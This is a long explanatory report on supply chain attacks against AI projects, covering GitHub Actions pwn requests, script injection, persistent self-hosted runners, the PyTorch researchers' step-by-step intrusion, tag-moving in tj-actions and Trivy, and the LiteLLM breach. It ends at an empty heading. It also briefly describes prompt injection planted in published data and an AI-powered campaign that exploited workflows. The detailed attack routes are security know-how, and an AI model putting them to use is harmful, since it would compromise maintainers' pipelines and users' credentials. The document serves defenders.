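# Attacks on AI model supply chains through build pipelines, code hosting and documentation tooling

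## How a model travels from repository to user, and where it can be altered

The supply chain of an AI model is everything the model depends on before it reaches a user: code, software libraries, training data, the trained model, the machines that build and test it, the sites that host it and the instructions for running it. A supply chain attack alters one of these parts, or steals the access needed to alter it, so that the harm reaches people through a source they already trust. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines the supply chain more narrowly, as only the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves a system's data and models. The wider definition is more useful for following an attack, because an attacker can also target the data and model files.

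Fernhill, an invented laboratory used here as an example, has five staff and a small language model that sorts hospital referral letters by urgency. It publishes the model together with its training dataset, a Python package that loads and runs the model, the training code, and a documentation site.

### The code repository

Fernhill keeps its code on GitHub, a code-hosting service, in a repository, a folder that includes the full history of its changes. Each time a staff member saves a set of changes, they create a commit. Every commit has a hash, a fingerprint of that exact state of the repository, and in practice nobody can change the content and keep the same hash. Hashes are hard to remember, so Fernhill attaches readable labels called tags, such as "v2.0", to the commits it wants people to use. Anyone with write access can usually move a tag to a different commit, so a user who requests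 v2.0 in March and again in June may get different code.

Outsiders can also propose changes to Fernhill's repository. They copy it to their own account (the copy is called a fork), edit the copy, and send Fernhill a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the original. Anyone can usually send one to a public project. Fernhill's staff read the changed lines and accept or decline them.

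An attacker who has write access, or whose pull request gets past a reviewer, can change the code that trains the model or the code that loads it. Training code runs on Fernhill's machines and affects the next version of the model, so a few altered lines could mislabel one class of letter. Loading code runs on every user's computer with that user's permissions, and in Fernhill's case those computers are inside hospitals.

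### The pipeline and the package registry

Fernhill tests, builds and publishes its software through a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, an automated system that runs when the repository changes. GitHub's own system is GitHub Actions. According to GitHub, a workflow is a file in the repository that sets out what should run, an event such as a new pull request starts it, and a server called a runner carries out the steps. A step may be a script that Fernhill wrote or an "action", a ready-made piece of automation that often comes from someone else. On the runners that GitHub supplies, each workflow run gets a fresh virtual machine.

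Fernhill has one workflow that tests pull requests, one that builds the documentation and one that publishes the package. The publishing workflow starts when staff add a version tag. It bundles the code and uploads it to PyPI, the package registry from which Python users install libraries. PyPI has to verify that the upload comes from Fernhill, so the workflow sends a token, a string that grants its holder certain rights on a service. Fernhill stores the token in the pipeline as a secret, a term for any password, key or token that workflows use to reach other services.

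In *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) examined 269,930 workflow runs from 107 open-source machine learning projects. They note that such runs may include handling data, training models and configuring special hardware, as well as the usual compiling and testing.

An attacker who controls a step in Fernhill's publishing run can insert code into the package without changing the repository, so the staff would find nothing wrong even if they read every line of their source. Cesarano and Monperrus add that the altered package can still carry a valid signature, because the legitimate build system produced it. An attacker who has the PyPI token can bypass both the repository and the pipeline and upload a release under Fernhill's name.

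Users can partly protect themselves by pinning dependencies, which means naming each one by an exact version or hash so that later changes do not reach them. Pinning does not help if the pinned release is itself bad.

### The model hub, the documentation site and the user

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Fernhill uploads its weights and its dataset of labelled letters to Hugging Face, a model hub (a platform that hosts models and datasets). According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the hub stores them in version-controlled repositories with a commit history and branches, so the terms used for code hosting also apply here.

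Someone with write access to these repositories could replace the weights or edit the dataset. Some file formats would also let them hide a program in the weights file. Pickle, a Python format that developers have long used for weights, can run code while it loads. The newer safetensors format stores only data, so loading it runs no code.

The pipeline also builds the documentation site. A workflow turns source text and code comments into web pages, which a hospital's developer uses to find out which package to install and which model to download. An attacker who can edit these pages can redirect installations without altering the real package. Changing one letter of its name in the installation instructions directs every reader who copies the line to the attacker's own package.

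By the time the model runs, the developer has read Fernhill's page, installed a package from PyPI and let the package fetch weights from Hugging Face. Checks along the way seem to be rare. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged and searched public code for their names. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in at least one project, and more than 21,000 mentions across over 5,000 repositories. They then extracted recurring patterns in how Python programs, excluding test files, use flagged models, and found no step in any pattern that verified where the model came from. These figures measure exposure and are weak evidence of actual harm. Nguyen et al. point out that a model with an unsafe file poses little risk until someone loads it, and that a name in a source file does not prove that anyone did.

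### Four outcomes that reports confuse

A headline about a "compromised AI project" can refer to several quite different events.

An attacker who tampers with a library, such as Fernhill's package, changes code that runs on the user's computer at installation or first use and can do anything other programs can do there. The weights may be untouched, and the model may sort letters as well as before while the package copies files. As with ordinary software, the remedy is to withdraw the release, publish a clean one, and treat every computer that ran the altered one as suspect.

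Tampering with a model's weights changes what the model does. The fullest breakdown of these changes is in the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which cyber-security agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026. It separates changes that degrade the whole model, changes that bias it on particular categories, and backdoors, where a hidden trigger causes abnormal behaviour in a model that otherwise performs normally. Fernhill's model might rank every letter correctly except those that mention one clinic.

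Pickle files cause much of the confusion between hidden code and model poisoning, because one file can hold both good weights and malicious code. NCSC NZ calls code hidden in a model file a "model serialisation attack" and treats it separately from model poisoning. Like a tampered library, the code harms the computer that loads it, and the model's answers need not change.

Tampering with data, or data poisoning, has a delayed effect. If someone edits Fernhill's dataset today, the model already on the hub doesn't change. The edit takes effect only when Fernhill, or anyone else who has downloaded the edited dataset, next trains on it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups training data and weights together under "Model Manipulation and Tampering", and puts packages, registries and pipelines in another group. Because of the delay, however, investigators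 have reason to treat data and weights separately. The weights can be clean even when the dataset is poisoned, and restoring the dataset does not repair a model that has already been trained on the poisoned version.

Stealing a credential such as an access token does not itself alter any files, but it can lead to any of the other outcomes that the token's permissions allow, sometimes much later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how an intruder used stolen GitHub tokens in October 2026 to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models. A project that discovers a theft therefore has to establish whether the thief used the token.

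### Attacks on a model in use

All of these differ from attacks on a deployed model, which leave the files alone and work through what the attacker sends to the model. NCSC NZ describes two main kinds. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the model misjudges, such as a junk message worded to pass a spam filter. In the other kind, the attacker queries or reverse-engineers the model to recover its training data or find out whether a particular record was in it. If a hospital employee discovers that certain phrasing makes Fernhill's model rate any letter as urgent, that is evasion. It is a supply chain attack if someone trained that response into the weights before the hospital downloaded them, and it then affects every other hospital with the same download.

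The boundary between supply chain attacks and attacks on a model in use is less clear for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that an AI system takes as an instruction. Prompt injection usually counts as a supply chain attack if the attacker plants the text in a dataset or documentation page that a project publishes and other people's AI systems read, because the text then travels down the supply chain like any other altered file. Typing the text into a chat window is usually an attack on a model in use.

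### Why AI projects are exposed

AI projects use repositories, pipelines and registries as ordinary software projects do, but they also have difficulties of their own, beginning with files that nobody can review by reading. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, a guide to the hub's storage, model and dataset files run to gigabytes or more, a few of them to terabytes, in binary formats that people cannot read by default. Fernhill's staff can see which lines change when a stranger proposes an edit to the code, but if someone replaces the weights, they see only that one very large file has replaced another. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can infer the behaviour of trained weights from inspection alone. Fernhill also cannot check the weights by retraining the model and comparing the two files, because small variations in how graphics processors order and round their calculations build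 up over training, so two runs of the same procedure give different weights. The hash of a weights file can confirm that the file is the one Fernhill published, but not how Fernhill, or an intruder, produced it.

Hardware is another difficulty. Much AI code runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and *Linac* (2026), a paper on a GPU library for linear algebra, calls standard runners "not generally sufficient" for testing such code on the hardware it is meant for. GitHub rents larger runners with GPUs to paying customers, but *Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration* (2025) notes that users still cannot specify the underlying hardware. Many projects therefore have a reason to attach their own machine, called a self-hosted runner. Long builds may be another reason, since a project's own machine has no time limit or per-minute charge. In the sample that Huang and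 colleagues studied, the longest 18% of runs took at least 39 minutes each and used about 80% of all build time. Self-hosted runners are less isolated, however. According to GitHub's *Self-hosted runners*, such a machine need not start clean for each job, so whatever one job leaves behind may still be there for the next. Microsoft's training page *Explore runners* warns against ever using self-hosted runners with public repositories, because strangers could run code on them. The *Linac* project limits the problem with a runner that works inside a container and deregisters itself at shutdown.

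AI software also depends on many other packages. In the terms of *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025), a library that Fernhill's package uses is a direct dependency, and a library that the first library needs is a transitive dependency. Flaws can spread along this chain just as features do. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects and counted 4,664 direct dependencies, or about 97 per project, which resolved to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) reports an average of 4.2 direct dependencies per PyPI project. Some of the gap comes from size rather than AI, since the 48 projects are production-grade systems and PyPI has many small libraries. The comparison still gives a rough idea of how many outside maintainers, most of them unknown to it, a laboratory like Fernhill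 trusts.

Finally, the pipeline of an AI project tends to hold valuable credentials in one place. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that one system may build the package, export the model and deploy it to customers. That system then needs credentials for the package registry, the model registry and the production servers. Cloud accounts with GPUs are also worth stealing because they are expensive to run. Some credentials give access to much more than the project that stores them. GitHub's *Compromised runners* gives the example of a developer's personal SSH key for GitHub, which gives access to all of that developer's own repositories and every repository they can reach through an organisation.

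For *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Mitiga scanned workflow files in 10,000 public AI repositories and reported that 70% of the repositories had at least one workflow with a critical or high-severity weakness. It listed Hugging Face tokens and cloud credentials among the secrets at risk. Mitiga, which sells security services, analysed the files without attempting any attack, so the figure may include weaknesses that can't be exploited in practice. It reported no comparable scan of projects outside AI, so it is unclear whether AI laboratories configure their pipelines worse than other developers do.

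## Strangers' code run by a project's build machines

Any open project has to run code that strangers wrote. When someone sends Fernhill a pull request, the pipeline runs the project's tests on the proposed code so that staff know whether it works before they read it. GitHub normally keeps this fairly safe. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, when a pull request comes from a fork, a workflow started by the ordinary "pull_request" event gets no secrets and a read-only access token.

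The fault arises when a pipeline runs code or text from an outsider while it has credentials or permissions that the outsider lacks, such as a publishing token or write access to the repository. The outsider can then use that access without stealing a password or persuading anyone to merge a proposed change.

### Pull requests that run in the project's own context

Some jobs need more permissions than the ordinary event gives them. Suppose Fernhill wants the pipeline to post test results as a comment under each pull request. Commenting requires write permission, so a staff member switches the workflow to the "pull_request_target" event. GitHub now runs the workflow in the context of Fernhill's own repository, with access to its secrets, a token that usually has write permission, and its build cache (files saved from one run and reused in later ones).

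This doesn't yet give the stranger control, because GitHub takes the workflow file from Fernhill's repository and the stranger cannot edit its steps. A workflow that only adds a label or a comment never uses the proposed code. The workflow becomes dangerous when one step downloads that code and a later step runs it, as any test does. The stranger then only needs to alter a test or a build script, which can read whatever credentials the job can reach and send them elsewhere. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and describes it as the root cause of multiple supply chain incidents.

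Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) traces one of those incidents, the "s1ngularity" attack on the build tool Nx, to this event. The same mistake gave attackers their first entry to the security scanner Trivy in February 2026, according to Trent's *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026).

### Script injection

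A workflow can also run a stranger's commands without downloading any of their code. Many workflows build a command from text that the contributor controls, such as the title of a pull request or the name of a branch. GitHub inserts that text into the script before passing the script to the shell, the program that runs commands. If the title contains the right punctuation, it ends the command that Fernhill wrote and begins another. The shell runs both, because nothing in the script marks which part came from outside.

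The harm an injected command can do depends on the event that starts the workflow. On an ordinary pull request from a fork, the command has only the few rights that the stranger's code would have had anyway. In a workflow that starts on "pull_request_target" or on a new comment, it runs with the project's rights. In December 2024 an attacker injected a command through a branch name to enter the pipeline of Ultralytics, which makes widely used computer vision models.

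The fix is usually small. Fernhill can pass the title to the script as a variable, which the shell treats as data if the script handles it properly. Finding every place that needs the fix takes longer, and attackers can automate the search too. Datadog Security Labs describes "hackerbot-claw", an AI-powered campaign that exploited untrusted input in workflows and ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. If a workflow passes the title to an AI agent, the same text can serve as prompt injection.

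### Self-hosted runners that keep their state

An attack through a self-hosted runner doesn't require the stranger's code and the project's secrets to be present at the same time. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, by security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that when a project attaches its own machine to a public repository with the default settings, any workflow in that repository can use it, including one from a fork. For an ordinary pull request, GitHub reads the workflow file from the result of merging the proposed changes into the original, so a stranger can edit the file to request the project's machine, even if the project never meant to test outside contributions there.

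That first run has no access to secrets. But a runner that a project installs with the default steps keeps its state between jobs, so a program that the first job starts in the background can keep running after the job ends. The project eventually sends the same machine a job of its own, with a more powerful token, and the background program reads that token.

Khan found this fault in the repository where GitHub maintained the disk images for its hosted runners. He corrected one character, which made him a recognised contributor, and then kept access to one of the build machines for five days in July 2023. He thought an attacker with the same access could very likely have put malicious code into the images that GitHub's customers use, but he acknowledged that only GitHub knew whether another check would have stopped it. GitHub paid him $20,000.

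### The PyTorch case

Khan and John Stawinski, a colleague at the security firm Praetorian, then identified thousands of repositories vulnerable to the same attack. One of their first targets was PyTorch, a framework for building and training models. Meta created it, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* describes what they did, based largely on Stawinski's own account.

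The researchers saw signs in PyTorch's public run logs that the project had self-hosted runners that kept their state between jobs. They also saw from earlier pull requests that workflows from past contributors started without approval. They therefore needed one accepted contribution, so they submitted a correction for a typo in a documentation file, and PyTorch's maintainers merged it.

The researchers next submitted an altered workflow in a draft pull request, because drafts did not notify the maintainers. The workflow ran on three of PyTorch's machines and installed a second copy of GitHub's own runner software on each, connected to a private account they controlled. Security tools were unlikely to flag this, because the machines were already running that software and connecting to GitHub. The researchers confirmed that they had full administrative rights on one of the machines.

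They then waited for a regular PyTorch job to arrive and copied its access token from the downloaded repository's settings. The token had write access, which they used to delete the logs of their own runs and add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release. An attacker could have used the same access to attach an altered program to that release.

The researchers still couldn't reach the most valuable secrets, because the workflow that used them ran on GitHub's machines and the stolen token couldn't edit workflow files. But that workflow called a script stored elsewhere in the repository, so they created a branch, changed the script there, and used the token to start the workflow on their branch. This gave them two personal access tokens belonging to PyTorch's automated accounts, with access to more than 93 repositories and administrative rights over several. The researchers thought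 they could use one account to propose a change to PyTorch's main code and the other to approve it, but they did not try.

They used a similar route to take keys to PyTorch's storage on Amazon's cloud, and confirmed that they could overwrite release files there. They did not know which users or services downloaded releases from that storage, so the reach of that part of the attack is uncertain. They did not alter any software that users ran.

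Stawinski and Khan reported the problem to Meta on 9 August 2023. In October, Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated. They disagreed, and in December Meta paid them $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had already earned $10,000 earlier in 2023 for running code on a single PyTorch runner. After Stawinski and Khan's report, PyTorch added several layers of controls but chose not to require approval for every contributor's pull request. The two had not tested the new controls when they published the case in January 2024.

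Praetorian published a similar finding about TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, in January 2024. TensorFlow had persistent self-hosted runners, let past contributors start workflows without approval, and exposed a token with write access. An attacker could have used these weaknesses to alter releases on GitHub and PyPI. TensorFlow's maintainers took the stricter course of requiring approval for workflows from all fork pull requests, and they made the token read-only for workflows on self-hosted runners.

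### Why approval for first-time contributors failed

All three projects had the obvious defence, GitHub's default setting at the time, which required a maintainer to approve workflows from anyone who had never contributed. After a first contribution, later workflows from the same account ran automatically. This holds back throwaway accounts, but one harmless change doesn't show that later ones will be safe. An attacker can correct a spelling mistake in a few minutes, and a maintainer who merges the correction has done nothing wrong. Khan says the same of the GitHub staff who accepted his.

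The setting's second gap is that it doesn't apply to workflows triggered by "pull_request_target", which GitHub starts without approval even when the sender is unknown (Miki, 2026). *Wide-ranging supply chain attack on GitHub* (Miki, 2026), a Japanese trade-press report, describes "prt-scan", a campaign that relied on this event. Between 11 March and early April 2026, someone using six accounts sent more than 500 malicious pull requests, at least 475 of them within 26 hours. The targets included SageMaker Core, a library for Amazon's machine learning service, and projects of the AI company Jina AI. The security firm Wiz put the success rate below 10%, and most of the targeted projects had restricted their workflows enough to escape harm. But Miki points out that a rate just under 10% could mean nearly 50 successes.

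### What each control stops

Requiring approval for all outside contributors closes the gap that the typo fixes opened. It would have held the altered workflows at GitHub, PyTorch and TensorFlow until someone looked at them. But safety then depends on how carefully that person looks. Fernhill's reviewer would have to read the proposed workflow files, tests and build scripts before they run, even on days when twenty harmless proposals are waiting.

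A single-use runner is a build machine that the project creates for one job and destroys afterwards, so a stranger's program cannot stay on it and wait for a later job with more valuable secrets. This would have stopped the PyTorch attack at the point where the researchers waited for a token. It doesn't help when the same job runs the stranger's code and has access to a secret, as in a pwn request. While the job runs, the code may also be able to reach other machines on the project's network, which matters for a laboratory that keeps its GPU servers and training data there.

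A read-only default token limits what an attacker can do after stealing it. At PyTorch, the researchers needed write access to delete logs, rename the release and start another workflow on their own branch, so a read-only token would have blocked all three steps. It would not have protected other secrets used in jobs on the machine they had compromised, because those secrets have their own permissions.

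The most thorough control is to test contributions separately from any job that holds secrets. GitHub Security Lab describes a way to do this with two workflows. The first starts on the ordinary event and runs the stranger's code without privileges. The second starts on the "workflow_run" event, after the first has finished, and has the privileges needed for the remaining work. At Fernhill, the first workflow would run the tests and save the results as a text file, and the second would post that text as a comment.

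The separation can fail when the first workflow passes its output to the second. The stranger's code produced the text file, so the stranger may have chosen its contents. If the second workflow inserts those contents into a command, Fernhill is again exposed to script injection. Running a program that the first workflow built would in effect recreate the pwn request. GitHub Security Lab therefore advises treating everything the first workflow passes on as untrusted.

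### GitHub's changes in 2025 and 2026

GitHub tightened several of its defaults in late 2025 and in 2026. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026), a company post of 28 July, lists the changes made since March 2026.

An earlier change, described in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), took effect on 8 December 2025. A "pull_request_target" workflow now always comes from the repository's default branch. Previously, a stranger could open a pull request against an old branch to run a dangerous version of the workflow that remained there.

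In June 2026 GitHub changed "checkout", the standard action for downloading a repository's code, so that it refuses a fork's code in the most common forms of pwn request. A project can opt out with a conspicuously named setting. GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older versions of checkout on 16 July, but the newsletter Main Branch says it took effect on 20 July. Workflows that refer to a movable label such as "v4" received the change automatically. Those that pin checkout to a commit hash or an exact version did not, so some of the more cautious projects have to update by hand. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, version 1 does not get the change.

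The refusal covers only that action and certain events. Workflows that download the fork's code with another command are still exposed, as are workflows triggered by a comment. The change also doesn't prevent script injection, which doesn't require downloading the fork's code.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes another new default. Workflows that outsiders can start now have read-only access to the main branch's cache. Attackers had used the cache to pass files to more privileged runs, including in the attacks on Ultralytics and TanStack.

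In July GitHub also began to hold workflow runs that it judges potentially malicious. GitHub (2026) says that someone with write access must approve them in an authenticated web session, so a stolen access token alone should not be enough to release a run. The measure is mainly aimed at intruders who use stolen credentials to add a malicious workflow.

The strongest change had not yet happened when Ose and Steindler wrote. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that GitHub would block the event in public repositories unless the owners explicitly allow it. GitHub postponed the block from 2 November to 2 December and scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each, so that projects could see which workflows would stop.

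| Change to GitHub Actions | Who has to act | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow always comes from the default branch (December 2025) | Nobody | An unsafe workflow on that branch |
| Checkout refuses fork code (June 2026) | Projects with exact pins must update | Other ways of downloading code; script injection |
| Read-only cache for outsiders' events (June 2026) | Nobody | Secrets available in the same job |
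| Rules on who and what may start workflows (June 2026, preview) | Administrators must write the rules | Anything the rules allow |
| Hold on suspicious runs (July 2026) | A collaborator must review each one | Runs that GitHub does not flag; careless approval |
| Network firewall (technical preview) | Projects must adopt it | It records outgoing traffic without blocking it |
| Block on "pull_request_target" (scheduled for 2 December 2026) | Owners who need the event must allow it | Private repositories; workflows that start on comments |

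None of these changes makes a self-hosted runner discard its state. Stawinski and Khan used an ordinary pull request at PyTorch, so neither the checkout change nor the December block would have stopped them. An administrator's rule on who may start workflows could have stopped them, and the July hold might have done so if GitHub had flagged the run.

Ose and Steindler's post also covers npm, the JavaScript package registry that GitHub owns, where the changes mostly limit the damage after a break-in. Some apply automatically. npm freezes a high-impact account for 72 hours after its email address is changed or a recovery code is used, and version 12 of its installation tool no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user approves them. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes.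 "Staged publishing", which holds a new release until a person approves it with a second login factor, applies only if maintainers switch it on.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that the moderate changes arrive automatically, while the strongest protections remain optional. That was a fair description in August, though the December block is a stricter default than anything before it. InfoQ also reports that developers disagree over whether npm should instead let authors sign their packages. One objection, which applies directly to the attacks described here, is that if a stranger controls the build machine where the signing happens, the machine will sign the altered package too.

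### How common the faults remain

*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) gives the largest recent count, using the categories of zizmor, a tool that checks workflow files for known weaknesses. In May 2026, 7,025 repositories behind PyPI packages had workflows with dangerous triggers, 21,166 had patterns that permit script injection, and 102,235 had workflows with broader permissions than they should have. These groups overlap. The counts are upper limits on what an attacker could exploit, since the files don't show whether a project has made its default token read-only or requires a reviewer's approval before a workflow can use its secrets.

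Script injection also accounted for 27 of the 49 security advisories about actions then in GitHub's public database, compared with eight for dangerous triggers. These counts are a better sign of which mistakes people have found in practice, although they are weak evidence about unreported attacks.

The evidence is thinner for AI projects. Mitiga's 70% figure for public AI repositories also covers other kinds of workflow weakness. Chierici (2025) reports in *Dangerous by default* that researchers at the security firm Sysdig tested live open-source projects outside that sample and gained access to dozens of them through insecure workflows. They were looking for weak projects, so their results don't show how common such weaknesses are in general.

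Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two security developers at the Python Software Foundation were still warning maintainers about events that let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets. The PyPI count predates GitHub's changes to checkout and the cache, so some of the 7,025 repositories with dangerous triggers are probably safer now. The checkout change does not fix script injection, and maintainers of the 21,166 repositories with that flaw still have to correct the scripts themselves.

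## Third-party build tools that change after a project has approved them

Even if Fernhill keeps strangers' pull requests away from its secrets, its workflows still run other people's code, because many of their steps are actions written by outside developers. For example, its publishing workflow runs a security scanner before it uploads the package. One line in the workflow file names the scanner's repository and a tag, such as "v2". Each time the workflow starts, GitHub looks up the commit that v2 currently points to, downloads it and runs it.

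Someone at Fernhill may have read the scanner's code before adding that line, but if anyone later moves v2, Fernhill's next run will use the new code. Nothing in Fernhill's repository changes, so there is no pull request to review and no new entry in the history. Every other project that names v2 gets the new code too. Developers of such tools often move tags to deliver fixes without asking thousands of users to edit their workflows. GitHub's 2026 change to checkout reached many projects this way. An attacker who takes over a tool can deliver malicious code by the same route.

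In March 2025 an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a pull request or commit has changed. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the attacker moved the tags v1 through v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit on 14 and 15 March. The new code wrote the pipeline's secrets into the run logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066* reports more than 23,000 affected repositories, though only those that ran the action in that period, with secrets it could access, could have leaked them.

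The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists cloud access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025). It also suspects that the attacker gained the access needed to alter tj-actions/changed-files through another compromised action, reviewdog/action-setup, which contained malicious code for just under two hours on 11 March.

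### How an attacker rewrote Trivy's tags

A longer chain began a year later with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their pipelines through an action called trivy-action. The attacker who got in through a "pull_request_target" workflow in late February 2026 took a privileged access token.

Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, says the replacement took a few days. During that time the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets as Aqua created them.

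The attacker returned on 19 March. At about 17:43 UTC, they moved almost every trivy-action tag to malicious commits, along with all seven tags of setup-trivy, a companion action that installs the scanner. They also used one of Aqua's automated accounts to start the official release process for a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the attacker disguised the moved tags. For each tag, they took the latest genuine code, replaced a single script, and copied the author's name, dates and message from the commit the tag used to point to. A tag from 2021 therefore still appeared to lead to a commit from 2021. An investigator could detect the forgery because GitHub had signed the original commits while the replacements had no signature, and because each supposedly old commit had a parent commit from March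 2026.

Projects that used the action had little reason to suspect a problem, because the altered script stole credentials and then ran the real scanner, which finished normally and printed its usual results. On GitHub's own runners, the malicious code searched the runner program's memory for secrets. On self-hosted runners, it searched more than 50 places where passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets are commonly stored.

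The attacker moved every trivy-action tag except 0.35.0, but reports disagree on how many that was. The security firm Socket counted 75 of 76, and Coopersmith (2026) repeated that figure in *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added*, posted to a security mailing list on 20 March. The maintainers' advisory gives 76 of 77, as does the 28 October 2026 version of OSV's vulnerability record, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026). Aqua's post uses both figures. The maintainers know their own repository best, so 76 of 77 is probably right.

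Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, three hours after it began. But the advisory lists version 0.69.4 and the setup-trivy tags as dangerous for another hour, and the trivy-action tags until about 05:40 the next morning. The attacker was still active on 22 March, when they published two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software images, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

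The malware's code attributed it to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua notes that anyone could have written that name, but considers the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's earlier work. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign from Trivy to a self-spreading program on npm, then to Checkmarx's KICS scanner, and finally to two Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx.

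### From the scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM can call models from many AI companies, so the computers that run it often hold API keys for several of them. Its pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that pipeline. Every step shared one environment, that environment held fixed credentials for publishing to PyPI, and the security check installed Trivy without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff believe a malicious copy of Trivy ran during a scan and read the credentials.

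That explanation is likely, but its details were unconfirmed when researchers first checked it. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of LiteLLM's scan logs from 19 to 24 March and found that every run in it had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM did not use trivy-action either, so the moved tags could not have been the route. Boost Security thought it more likely that a pipeline job or a developer's computer had downloaded the malicious version, 0.69.4, from GitHub or Docker Hub. A scan outside the sample could also have installed it. The Trivy advisory says that 0.69.4 also reached the Linux package channels, one of which supplied LiteLLM's scanner, and stayed available for about three hours.

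Whatever the route, the scan job had far more access than a scanner needs. Boost Security counted over 230 secrets that the job could access, including the PyPI password, GitHub tokens, database addresses and keys for dozens of AI services.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's repository and pipeline. Its malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. Thirteen minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.82.8, which added a file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program loaded LiteLLM. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

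According to Integrity360, a security company, the startup file in the more aggressive version accidentally kept launching copies of itself, which crashed a machine at FutureSearch and led researchers there to the malware. Someone posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. An hour later the attacker, who by then controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, closed the warning. Hijacked accounts buried it under 293 comments, such as thanks for a helpful answer. The attacker then used Dholakia's account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes, exposing files from customers' production systems.

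Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, a figure many news reports repeated. In Integrity360's timeline, PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, after nearly three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's records are the best evidence, and they rule out the 40-minute figure because the first user report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.

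In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this number with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40–50% of all installations took whatever version was newest. There were fewer victims than downloads, since one pipeline may install the same package many times a day.

### The count of exposed organisations

The extent of the damage became clearer five months later. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of the stolen data, containing 433,909 files. The firm linked 118,829 of the records, each a snapshot of a pipeline run, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. TechRadar (2026) also names Airbus's US defence business, Thales and the London Stock Exchange Group. The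 files contained cloud keys, passwords and keys for AI services, which a thief could use to run models at the owner's expense.

Another security firm, CloudSEK, estimated that more than 2,500 organisations were potentially exposed. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) also reports CloudSEK's claim that the attack affected about 434,000 pipelines. That is almost exactly the number of files Hudson Rock found, so CloudSEK may have counted each file as a separate pipeline.

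Both firms sell information about such leaks and have an interest in reporting large numbers. A company's domain in the archive also doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials, and the domain can point to the wrong victim. In one record, the email address belonged to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Hudson Rock also found many files with working secrets but no name attached, so their owners aren't in the count and may not know about the theft.

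### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

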